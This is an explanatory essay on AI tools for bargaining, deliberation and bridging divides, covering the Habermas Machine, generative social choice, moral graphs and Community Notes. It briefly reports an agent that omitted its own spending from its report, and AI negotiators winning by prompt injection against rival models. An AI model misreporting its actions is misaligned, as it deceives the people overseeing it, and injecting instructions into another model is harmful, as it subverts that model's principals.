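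Even if people's extrapolated selves agreed, the people themselves might not. Forethought asks us to imagine explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. A villager might find the conclusions of her extrapolated self just as baffling, and see no reason to obey them. Yudkowsky didn't want the machine to argue with people or show them its reasoning, because he thought people should work out their own philosophies. His machine could therefore act on an agreement that no living person had made, while the villagers still disagreed with each other.

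### Trading between moral views

People who will never agree may still be able to help each other. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, and gives about $100 a year to fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor and doesn't think animals matter morally. They make a deal in which she gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty and he stops eating meat.

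Suppose 1 per cent of Victoria's income is $400, so that she gives the poor $300 more than before. Paul would pay $100 a year for the convenience of eating meat, and he values the extra $300 for the poor at $300. Victoria would pay $500 a year to have another person give up meat. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that she puts no value on the extra help for the poor.

| | What they give up | What it costs them | What the other's promise is worth to them | Gain |
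|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | $300 more a year for the poor | $300 | $500 | $200 |
| Paul | Meat | $100 | $300 | $200 |

Paul wouldn't give up meat for the animals' sake, and Victoria wouldn't give another $300 for the sake of the poor. The deal works because what each gives up matters more to the other. Paul still thinks animals don't matter, so they have reached a compromise without their values converging.

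Even people on opposite sides of a question can trade. In Ord's other example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the charities are equally effective, the two gifts cancel out. Both like Oxfam, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000. The deal can still work if they disagree about how effective the charities are. If each thinks his or her own charity is twice as effective as the other, each sees the two original gifts as equivalent to a single $500 gift to his or her own charity. Each should still accept if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to that charity.

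The gains from bargaining depend on people wanting different things. Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who both care most about worship but have different gods, and Claudia, who cares most about the environment. Annie can probably strike a better bargain with Claudia than with Bob, although she has more in common with Bob. Two villages on the river have little to exchange if both want as much water as possible in August, but if one needs water in spring and the other in August, each could get nearly all it wants.

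Forethought applies this to the distant future. If one group wanted a pleasant, familiar paradise and another wanted as much happiness as possible, the first might take our galaxy and the second all the others that people could reach. Both would get almost everything they wanted. But two groups that want to fill the whole universe with different things can do little for each other unless some arrangement serves both aims at once. Trade therefore helps least with the kind of agents Carlsmith worries about in his argument.

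### Why such trades are rare

A few moral trades do happen. Kaufman (2015), in *Ethics trading*, describes one with a vegan friend who missed cheese. He sometimes passes up meat he would have eaten, and in exchange the friend has some cheese. On a larger scale, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in 1987, and Bolivia agreed to protect parts of the Amazon. Governments and charities have since made more than 140 such swaps, according to Pelc (2025), in *Who’s Afraid of Moral Trade?*

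Pelc, a political scientist, ran two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. He asked about deals like Rebecca and Christopher's, in which opponents send their donations to a neutral cause. Large majorities seemed open to such deals, even on abortion, though more people accepted them on party politics. People with strong views were less willing, which is discouraging because they cause much of the conflict. When Pelc tried to normalize the idea by mentioning that legislators trade votes, respondents became less willing. The paper is an early draft, and agreeing to a deal in a survey is easier than keeping one for a year.

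The respondents' main practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word, and each side does gain by cheating. If Paul secretly eats meat while Victoria pays, he gains $300 instead of $200. If she secretly keeps her money while he eats lentils, she gains $500. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the river again. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post about Ord's idea, uses "factual trust" for confidence that the other person will do what he promised. Victoria also needs to trust that Paul wasn't going to give up meat anyway, which is harder to check because nobody can observe what he would have done without the deal. Christopher has the same problem if Rebecca never meant to give the $1,000 she offers to redirect.

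The second worry in Pelc's survey was that people shouldn't buy and sell their principles. A woman who believes abortion is murder may feel that bargaining over it treats it as less than murder. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, were more open to trade than people who judge acts by rules, and atheists were more open than believers.

Political polarisation also makes trade harder. Rebecca and Christopher needed a charity that both liked. Pelc argues that as people's views on diet, religion and charity line up with their party, they find fewer causes that neither side regards as the enemy's.

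### Threats and unequal power

Ord judges a trade against a *default*, which is what would happen without the trade. Each person accepts only trades they consider at least as good as the default. This protects people from bad deals as long as nobody can tamper with the default.

A threat manipulates the baseline against which a bargain's gains are measured. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob pays her $900, and he would pay up to $1,000 to prevent it. Paying leaves him $100 better off than if she carried out the threat, but $900 worse off than if she had never thought of it. If he refuses and she carries it out, the animals suffer as well. Forethought considers this one of the most serious dangers of a world run by bargaining, because on many moral views a small amount of deliberate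 harm could outweigh a great deal of good. It adds that decent people may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose wealth to those who do.

Unequal power affects bargains even without threats. Suppose the upper village, which controls the gate, would harvest 70 tonnes of grain without an agreement, and the lower village 30. By coordinating, they could harvest 120 tonnes together. If they split the extra 20 evenly, the upper village gets 80 and the lower village 40. Both are better off, but the upper village won't voluntarily accept less than 70, so bargaining won't correct the original division if the lower village thinks it was unjust.

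Those who have nothing to offer can't bargain. Animals and people not yet born depend on someone who cares about them and has something to trade. This can work well when the other side gives up little, as Paul did. It works badly if a few people hold nearly all the power, because then it is less likely that any of them cares.

### What AI could change

AI could help most by reducing the cost of bargaining. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people had clear rights and bargaining were free, they would deal with nuisances efficiently whoever held the rights at first. He knew that bargaining is seldom free. Suppose a mill in the upper village runs at night and keeps 60 households in the lower village awake. Each household would pay $4 a week for silence, or $240 in total, and stopping at night would cost the miller $150, so a deal would produce a gain of $90. But if each household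 has to spend an evening negotiating, and values that evening at $2, the talks cost $120 and no deal is made. If an AI delegate could negotiate for each household for ten cents, the talks would cost $6.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier (2025) argues that personal AI agents could bargain over many everyday conflicts that people now leave to regulators or put up with. Forethought similarly expects superintelligent delegates to find deals that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

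Making negotiation easier doesn't make people honest. Each household would like the mill to stop and its neighbours to pay, so it has a reason to tell its delegate to play down how much the noise bothers it. The miller has a reason to exaggerate his costs. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and either might value the thing more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Their theorem is about incentives and private information, so smarter negotiators can't get around it unless they can prove what their principals want.

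Experiments with language models suggest that delegates create problems of their own. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held well over 100,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents reached more deals, while dominant ones took a larger share of the deals they made. Some entrants gained an advantage through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions to the other side's model. In another 2025 study, *The Automated but Risky Game*, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents buy and sell consumer goods for their users. Some models got much better prices than others, and some overspent. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer blunders. But even if everyone's model improved, whoever had the best one would still have an advantage,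 and the upper village can afford to pay more for its model.

AI could also help with distrust by checking whether people keep their promises. A program could read Paul's grocery receipts and report to Victoria only whether he had bought meat. But both would have to trust the program, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 with an agent that left its own spending out of its report shows why they might not. The program also couldn't show Victoria what Paul would have eaten without the deal.

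Being able to make binding commitments could help people cooperate, but it could also help them coerce each other. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make possible "iron-clad contracts", which neither side could break. The villages could then agree to share water in August without fearing that the upper one would change its mind in July. But the upper village could use the same technology to build a machine that empties the reservoir unless the lower village hands over its pasture. Today the lower village might refuse, expecting the upper village to back down because it needs the reservoir too. It couldn't expect that of a machine that nobody can call off. Dafoe and colleagues list commitment among the main capabilities that cooperative AI needs, but they also warn that such capabilities can be used for coercion.

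The villages could try to agree beforehand that nobody may build machines of that kind. Forethought isn't sure that every party would accept such a law or that it would last, since those best placed to make threats would have to give up their advantage. The chances may be better early on, while nobody knows who will have the strongest machines.

A similar argument supports agreeing early on how to divide resources. Forethought points out that people of modest means can often get most of what they want from a small share, but once they are enormously rich, they may want ever more of whatever is left. The villagers might find it easier to agree now, while most of them want only enough water for their fields. But they would be bargaining before the reflection that Yudkowsky hoped would improve their values, and an unbreakable contract would hold them to whatever they wanted at the time.

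## AI systems that draft statements opposed groups can accept

If the two villages reach a bargain, somebody has to write it down, and the wording can start another quarrel. "The upper village will give water to the lower village" makes the water sound like a gift, while "The upper village will stop withholding water" makes it sound stolen. Several research teams have built AI systems that read what people on each side have written and draft statements that both sides might accept.

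People might accept such a statement because they have changed their minds, or because they agreed all along without knowing it. They may also approve of the same wording but interpret it differently. For example, the villagers might all sign a promise to share the water "fairly" while having different ideas of what is fair, and their agreement would probably break down when water runs short.

### How the Habermas Machine works

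*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system developed by a team mostly from Google DeepMind and tested with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The system works like a mediator who meets each party privately before proposing anything to the group.

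A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spends about 15 minutes on it.

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, which takes five minutes and comes to 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 statements that might speak for the whole group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, given what that person wrote.
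4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the drafting and the simulated vote to get several winners.
5. The people rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately criticises the favourite. The system drafts revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and the people rank those too.
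7. Each person chooses between the best early statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements two at a time, and a statement that beats all the others wins. When the majorities form a cycle, as they did on the water board, the rule compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which is important when a language model drafts 16 statements from the same five opinions.

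The developers trained both models on data from 2,473 earlier participants. They trained the drafting model on statements that groups had rated highly, and the smaller model on people's rankings of statements. This training therefore favors statements that people will endorse, whether or not the statements are true or workable.

### The machine against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They picked one member of each group at random as the mediator, trained her to write group statements, and promised her a bonus whenever the group liked her statement best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent.

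That is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. The comparison also left out the round of criticism. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, and length affected people's ratings, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

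Tessler and colleagues base their case for the machine on speed and scale rather than superior skill. It writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. The researchers think a newer model could handle hundreds of opinions at once, though they tested groups of five at most.

### Whether people changed their minds

Before and after each session, participants rated how far they agreed, for each question, with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers scored a group by the gap between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. A group split 3 to 2 scores 20, and a group split 4 to 1 scores 60.

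The average score rose by about 8 points. A group's score rises by 40 when one person moves from the smaller side to the larger, so the average gain is equivalent to one such move in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

People's own reports are consistent with this. In 30 per cent of cases they said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60 per cent that it hadn't changed. Yet in two thirds of cases they said the group's final statement expressed their present view better than the opinion they had first written. So in at least about a quarter of cases, a person reported no change of view but still preferred the group's statement to their own. For those people, the machine seems to have found an overlap that already existed, or a better way to express their view.

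It is less clear that the machine caused the changes that did occur. In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediator, and their groups ended up no less divided. This suggests that hearing other views isn't enough. But the people in the control experiment also wrote no criticisms, so they had less reason to think the question through. Opinions also converged in a similar way in the rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so a good statement may have this effect whoever writes it.

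Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately before and after each session, which lasted about an hour. Participants who moved towards the group may have moved back within days.

### The minority's share of the statement

About 77 per cent of the discussions began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of them and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent, so people moved towards the larger side somewhat more often than the smaller one.

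To find out whether the statements favoured the majority, the researchers used software to convert every opinion and group statement into numbers and place it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight each side had in each statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticising the first draft gained them more than their proportional share.

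This is good evidence that the machine didn't just write down what most people thought. But the line shows only how far a statement leans to one side. A revised statement about the river could be exactly halfway between the villages and still leave out the lower villagers' main argument, that their grandparents dug the channel.

### A citizens' assembly without experts

Most of these participants came from an online platform, so the team repeated the exercise with 200 people selected to resemble the UK population by the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023, and all the groups discussed the same nine questions. Division fell by a similar amount, so the main result is less likely to have come from an unusual sample, but the same team ran both tests.

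Every group had the same questions, so the researchers could see whether opinions in separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts.

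Real citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts first, but this one didn't. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine gives people no information and only looks for common ground among those who are already informed. If five villagers wrongly believe that the reservoir is full, the machine can help them agree on a plan that uses more water than they have. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts, and think any real use should be part of a larger process. They don't report any decision that followed from the assembly.

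### Disputes about what deliberation is for

Some critics accept these results but doubt that agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several such objections from 2025. Volpe argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. In Volpe's reading, Habermas thought that people need some agreement before they can deliberate well, but not that deliberation should steer them towards agreement. Palomo Hernández argues that every design choice, including what to maximise, reflects an opinion about what deliberation ought to achieve. A system designed to describe the disagreement as sharply as possible could produce a very different statement from the same five opinions.

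*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by Tessler and others, defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. By this definition, a group statement hasn't failed if people approve it without changing their minds. The statement can also set out where people differ, so that they can vote or negotiate on those points alone. It should then make the next vote or negotiation go better, but the 2024 experiments ended before that stage.

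*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who deal only with a mediator lose the chance to get to know each other, which Jonker feared might happen to the two keepers at the sluice.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further in the direction that worries such critics by proposing that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that AI mediators save work for the organisers but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion continues. A villager with an AI representative wouldn't have to spend her evening deliberating, but she would hear none of her neighbours' arguments and so have no occasion to change her mind. She might also be surprised by what her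 representative had accepted.

### Several statements instead of one

A single statement that everybody accepts may have very little content. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore look for a short list of statements, called a slate, so that every large group with a common view has one that represents it.

Ordinary voting rules need a fixed list of options. In the Brexit referendum, for instance, nobody could vote for a compromise because the ballot didn't offer one. Fish and colleagues use a language model to write new statements, which a voting rule can't do. The model also does a second task beyond a voting rule, predicting how each person would rate a statement for how well it captures her view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

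Suppose six villagers want a slate of two statements, so each statement should represent three people. The table shows how they would rate three possible statements.

| | Dora | Emil | Finn | Greta | Hugo | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the water by population | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Share the water equally | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Everyone should use water with care | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

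The process first scores each statement by the lowest rating it gets from the three people who like it most. Sharing by population scores 5, because Dora, Emil and Finn all rate it 5 or more. Equal sharing scores 4 and using water with care scores 3. The process puts sharing by population on the slate, assigns it to those three people, and sets them aside. Among Greta, Hugo and Iris, the lowest rating is 0 for sharing by population, 4 for equal sharing and 3 for using water with care, so equal sharing takes the other place on the slate.

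A system built to pick a statement nobody disliked would have chosen the advice to use water carefully, which does nothing to resolve the dispute.

Fish and colleagues prove that their process always satisfies *balanced justified representation*. With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement represents *n*/*k* people. A slate fails if at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their assigned statements below it. For example, a slate with one statement for sharing by population and one for using water with care would fail, because Greta, Hugo and Iris would all rate equal sharing 4 or more but rate both statements on the slate 3 or less.

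In practice nobody lists the three statements beforehand. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, but only if the model always finds the best one and predicts every rating correctly. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) described this method as the only one so far with such a guarantee. The Habermas Machine's voting rule picks a single winning statement, which isn't guaranteed to reflect any particular group's views.

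A language model can read only a limited amount of text, so it can't always take in everyone's opinions. Fish and colleagues prove that random samples are enough if opinions aren't too complicated. They measure this with a number *d*, the size of the largest set of people for which some statement could appeal to any chosen part of the set and to nobody else in it. The sample has to grow roughly in line with

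*k*⁴ × (*d* + log(*k*/δ)),

where δ is the chance of failure that the organisers will accept. The total population doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample that is large enough for a big town is large enough for a country. It could still be a large sample, since *k*⁴ is already 625 for a slate of five.

Real models also make mistakes. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), proves that the guarantee weakens gradually as these errors grow. If the predicted ratings are off by at most β, and the model's statements fall short of the best possible ones by at most δ (a different quantity from the δ above), the ratings in the guarantee can drop by up to 2β + δ. Errors of half a point in each could lower those ratings by up to 1.5 points on the seven-point scale. The sequel also lets statements take up different amounts of a fixed budget, so a long statement could use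 up more of the slate than a short one.

### A slate on abortion

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion, one of the most divisive subjects in American politics. They asked 100 US residents to write at length about it, and OpenAI's GPT-4o produced a slate of five statements from the answers. Three supported legal abortion, one opposed it, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but would allow it in cases of special hardship.

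A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

Much of this success may come from the model rather than the voting theory. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. The researchers also tested the guarantee by looking for neglected groups. A group was neglected if all its members would have rated the same statement from the other slate above a certain level, while rating their own assigned statements below it. The largest neglected group had five people under the new process and nine under the simple request. Both slates passed this test, since a group needs 20 people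 to deserve a statement of its own.

The researchers didn't require participants to change their minds or try to persuade them to. The process describes a disagreement accurately, which may be useful to the people who disagree because they can at least see their positions in words they would accept. But participants rated only individual statements. The researchers didn't ask opponents of abortion whether a slate with three statements against their position was a fair picture of the country.

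For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest checking the slate with a vote that doesn't rely on the model. People would vote on the slate and on statements written by other participants, and would adopt the slate only if the vote revealed no neglected group large enough to deserve a statement.

### The moral graph

Both methods so far start from people's opinions on a question. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) instead ask people which values they consider wiser in a particular situation. They designed this interview method to set a target for training AI, but it also leads people with opposed views to endorse the same values, at least for a chatbot to follow. Edelman and colleagues later cited it in their proposal for full-stack alignment.

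Klingefjord and colleagues count a consideration in a choice as a value only if it reflects something the person cares about for its own sake. A man choosing a restaurant where he can reconnect with an old friend might check that it is open and look for a place that allows an intimate conversation. Both affect his choice, but only the second is a value in this sense. The interview with the chatbot produces a *values card*, which lists what the person pays attention to in such a choice. Two people who both say they value honesty may get different cards, because one watches for doubts about the evidence and the other for ways the listener might misunderstand.

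The *moral graph* connects these cards with arrows. An arrow from one value to another means that most participants who judged the pair thought the second value wiser in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. Before judging each pair, participants read a short story that GPT-4 wrote about a person who moves from the first value to the second.

PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, combines the judgements so that they build on each other. If some people think value A is wiser than value B, and others think value D is wiser than A, the first judgement also counts in favour of D. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to hiring by asking everyone for the best person they know, and then asking the people they name the same question.

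They tried the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and politics. Participants chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third was about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. About 97 per cent of participants arrived at a values card, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

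The graph also gave weight to experience without anyone appointing experts, though the evidence for this is a single promising example. A value called "Informed Autonomy", which came from women who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

About 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. These answers are the best evidence that the exercise affected how people saw each other. They came from a single session with a median length of 15 minutes, so they don't show whether the respect lasted.

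There are reasons to be careful about the agreement itself. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. A reader who agrees that a fictional person became wiser may not have adopted the new value. Each participant also saw only three stories, so there were at most 1,500 judgements, an average of no more than 15 for each of the 100 arrows.

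The method also avoids some of the conflict. The interviewer steers people away from slogans about what the law should be and asks what they pay attention to when making their own choices. Two people may agree that a chatbot should help the girl find someone experienced to talk to, and still vote on opposite sides of an abortion referendum. The villagers on the river might likewise agree that a wise keeper listens before he touches the gate, but they would still have to decide where he should set it.

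### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The hardest test took place during the war in Gaza that followed the attack of 7 October 2023. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. They ran the process between April and July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, and treated the participants as three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel.

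The participants, about 100 in the first phase and about 120 in the second, don't represent these populations. All of them already worked as peacebuilders in civil society organisations, and they chose to take part. Even so, relations between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders had grown tense, and many people doubted that a joint dialogue could achieve anything.

Each side therefore met separately first. Participants answered questions anonymously online and voted on each other's answers. Since nobody could vote on everything, software estimated the missing votes. The organisers then used bridging to choose among the answers, mainly by scoring each one by its support in the group that liked it least. An answer that 95 per cent of one side, 90 per cent of another and 60 per cent of the third agree with scores 60. A GPT-4 model condensed the chosen answers into clear statements, speakers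 of the local languages checked them, and the participants voted on the statements. That last vote used no estimates, so an error by the model could not by itself make the sides appear to agree.

In the separate meetings, people named "red lines", meaning things they would refuse to do themselves and things they would not accept from the other side. The two sides' red lines matched surprisingly well. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians.

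One of the Israeli red lines ruled out any justification of the attack of 7 October. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers and stakeholders reviewed it, some worried that it would stop people from discussing why the attack had happened. The group, rather than the language model, came up with a distinction between justifying the attack (claiming it was right) and explaining what caused it. This distinction in wording let people discuss a subject that might otherwise have ended the conversation.

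The joint meeting, held in Hebrew, Arabic and English, produced five demands for world leaders. At least 90 per cent of the participants on each side supported each demand, and the participants ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. They also agreed on five messages to people in the region. At least 84 per cent on each side supported even the least popular message, which called for an end to occupation and settlement expansion.

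Konya and colleagues call their work a case study rather than research, and they had no control group. They didn't publish a comparison of people's views before and after, so the results don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The process seems to have mostly found existing agreement, because the software selected answers that people on every side already liked. Finding that agreement still had some value, because many of those involved had doubted that there was any.

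The published figures also make the process look slightly more successful than it was. The organisers published only selected results, to avoid giving anyone material for stirring up division, so readers can't see how many proposals failed. Konya and colleagues add that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones, and that selecting for agreement may favour the bland. "Recognize both sides' trauma" would require little of a government. The demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages would require a great deal, but it doesn't specify who must act first or what happens next, which negotiators have to settle.

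This process had a clearer route to action than the other three methods. The Alliance deals regularly with governments, and the organisers chose the subjects with that in mind. They turned the five demands into a joint letter for the Alliance to use in its briefings and campaigns, but they don't report that any leader acted on it.

The language model's clearest contribution was speed. Konya and colleagues estimate that several parties can take months to agree on a summary of so many sensitive answers. With the model, it took a few hours, which made it practical to hold four rounds of dialogue in four months.

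The method grew out of OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which also helped to fund the work on generative social choice. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the programme's ten teams and found that the teams shared assumptions they seldom stated. The paper encourages other kinds of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. In the peacebuilders' case, people outside the industry did much of the work. The Alliance brought the participants together, and representatives of both peoples reviewed the questions, the statements and the results. There was no control group, so nobody can say how much of the agreement depended on the software and how much on the Alliance and the representatives.

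## AI systems that change how people see and talk to each other

The peacebuilders and the people who tested the Habermas Machine had all agreed to take part in a dialogue. Most people meet their political opponents less deliberately, in a social media feed or an online argument. AI systems can affect these encounters by choosing which posts people see, adding corrections to posts, or suggesting kinder wording before somebody sends a message.

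These systems may reduce hostility without reducing disagreement. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) distinguishes *affective polarization* (dislike of people on the other side) from *ideological polarization* (disagreement over policy). A farmer in the lower village might stop thinking of the upper villagers as thieves and still want half the water. The villages might also agree on how to divide the water but still hate each other.

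### The case for bridging

People can read only a tiny part of what is available, so feeds, search engines and newspapers mostly choose what they see. Social media feeds mostly favour posts that are likely to get clicks, comments and shares. Ovadya and Thorburn argue that this gives people who want an audience a reason to be inflammatory. They propose that feeds should also reward bridging, for example by giving weight to *diverse approval*, which means approval from people on opposing sides. A politician who wanted attention would then gain by writing something that her opponents' supporters also liked.

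Ovadya and Thorburn want to increase understanding and trust between opposed groups, not to make everyone think alike. People often believe that the other side is more extreme than it is, and a feed could correct this without changing what anybody wants. Showing people posts from the other side would not be enough, because research suggests that such exposure can make division worse. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that it is unclear how much digital media cause affective polarization, or whether rewarding posts that bridge divides would change how people write.

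### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known working example of bridging is Community Notes. Contributors on X write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X, then called Twitter, started the programme in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe an algorithm that predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

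predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

The constant *μ* reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful overall, and *i*ᵤ reflects how lenient this rater is. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note term *i*ₙ is the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain.

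Only *i*ₙ determines what happens to the note. If *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, the note appears under the post for everyone to see. If *i*ₙ is −0.08 or lower, the note counts as not helpful. Notes in between need more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same thresholds.

The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from the ratings alone, by finding the numbers that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. It also penalizes large numbers, five times more heavily for the general, rater and note terms (0.15) than for the viewpoints (0.03). As a result, it explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before attributing any to a note's helpfulness.

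Suppose the two villages share a message board, and somebody posts that the reservoir is empty. Three people from the upper village and Mina, from the lower village, rate three notes on the post. To keep the sums simple, suppose the upper villagers each have a viewpoint of +1 and Mina has a viewpoint of −1, all four are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), the general constant is 0.5, and there is no penalty.

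| Note | Jon (upper) | Kaja (upper) | Lars (upper) | Mina (lower) | Note term *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The lower village wasted it all" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "The gauge is probably broken" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "The gauge read half full this morning" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Viewpoint fully explains the ratings of the first note. If the note has a viewpoint of +0.5, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for each upper villager and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for Mina, so the note term is 0. With these simplified numbers, the note term is the average of the two villages' average ratings, minus 0.5. For the second note, the upper village's average is 0.67 and Mina's rating is 1, so the note term is 0.83 − 0.5 = 0.33. Only the third note passes 0.40.

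Three of the four raters liked each of the first two notes, so a simple vote would score the notes equally. The algorithm scores the second note higher because its support came from both villages. The upper village also gets no advantage from having three raters when Mina's village has only one.

X's actual scale of viewpoints has only one dimension. According to X's documentation, quoted in *Two Fault Lines* (2026), this avoids overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the data), and X expects to add dimensions as the data grow. In practice the scale closely follows left and right in politics. If people also divide along another line, such as religion, the scale may miss it, and a note that one religious group rejects could still appear to have support from both sides.

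### Accuracy, delay and coverage

Two opposed groups can both approve of a false note, so researchers have to check accuracy separately. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, and notes about a battle that began an hour ago may be less reliable.

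Notes also change what people believe. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users and found that those who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post's main claim. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Their earlier survey gives the most direct evidence that bridging improves on counting votes. It compared the algorithm's notes with notes chosen by a supermajority vote, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be "helpful". Democrats found the algorithm's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about 10 points more.

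The surveys measured agreement about facts, not hostility or agreement on policy. Notes made people less likely to agree with the post's claim but had little effect on whether they called the post "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues speculate that some readers accepted the correction but felt that the post expressed a larger truth. A villager could likewise learn that the reservoir is half full and still think the post was right about how the other village behaves.

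In a separate experiment on Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the posts. But notes can have this effect only once they appear. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, found that notes which got a verdict typically took about six hours to get it. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) also found that notes appear too slowly, and reports that in November 2025 X responded to such criticism by testing a new way of combining ratings.

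R Street found that only 8.9 per cent of notes written by people reached the public. Among those that got a verdict, the share was 68.5 per cent, so about 87 per cent of the notes never got one. Many of these had too few ratings. A filter held back others because their early support came mainly from one side, even if most of their ratings were positive.

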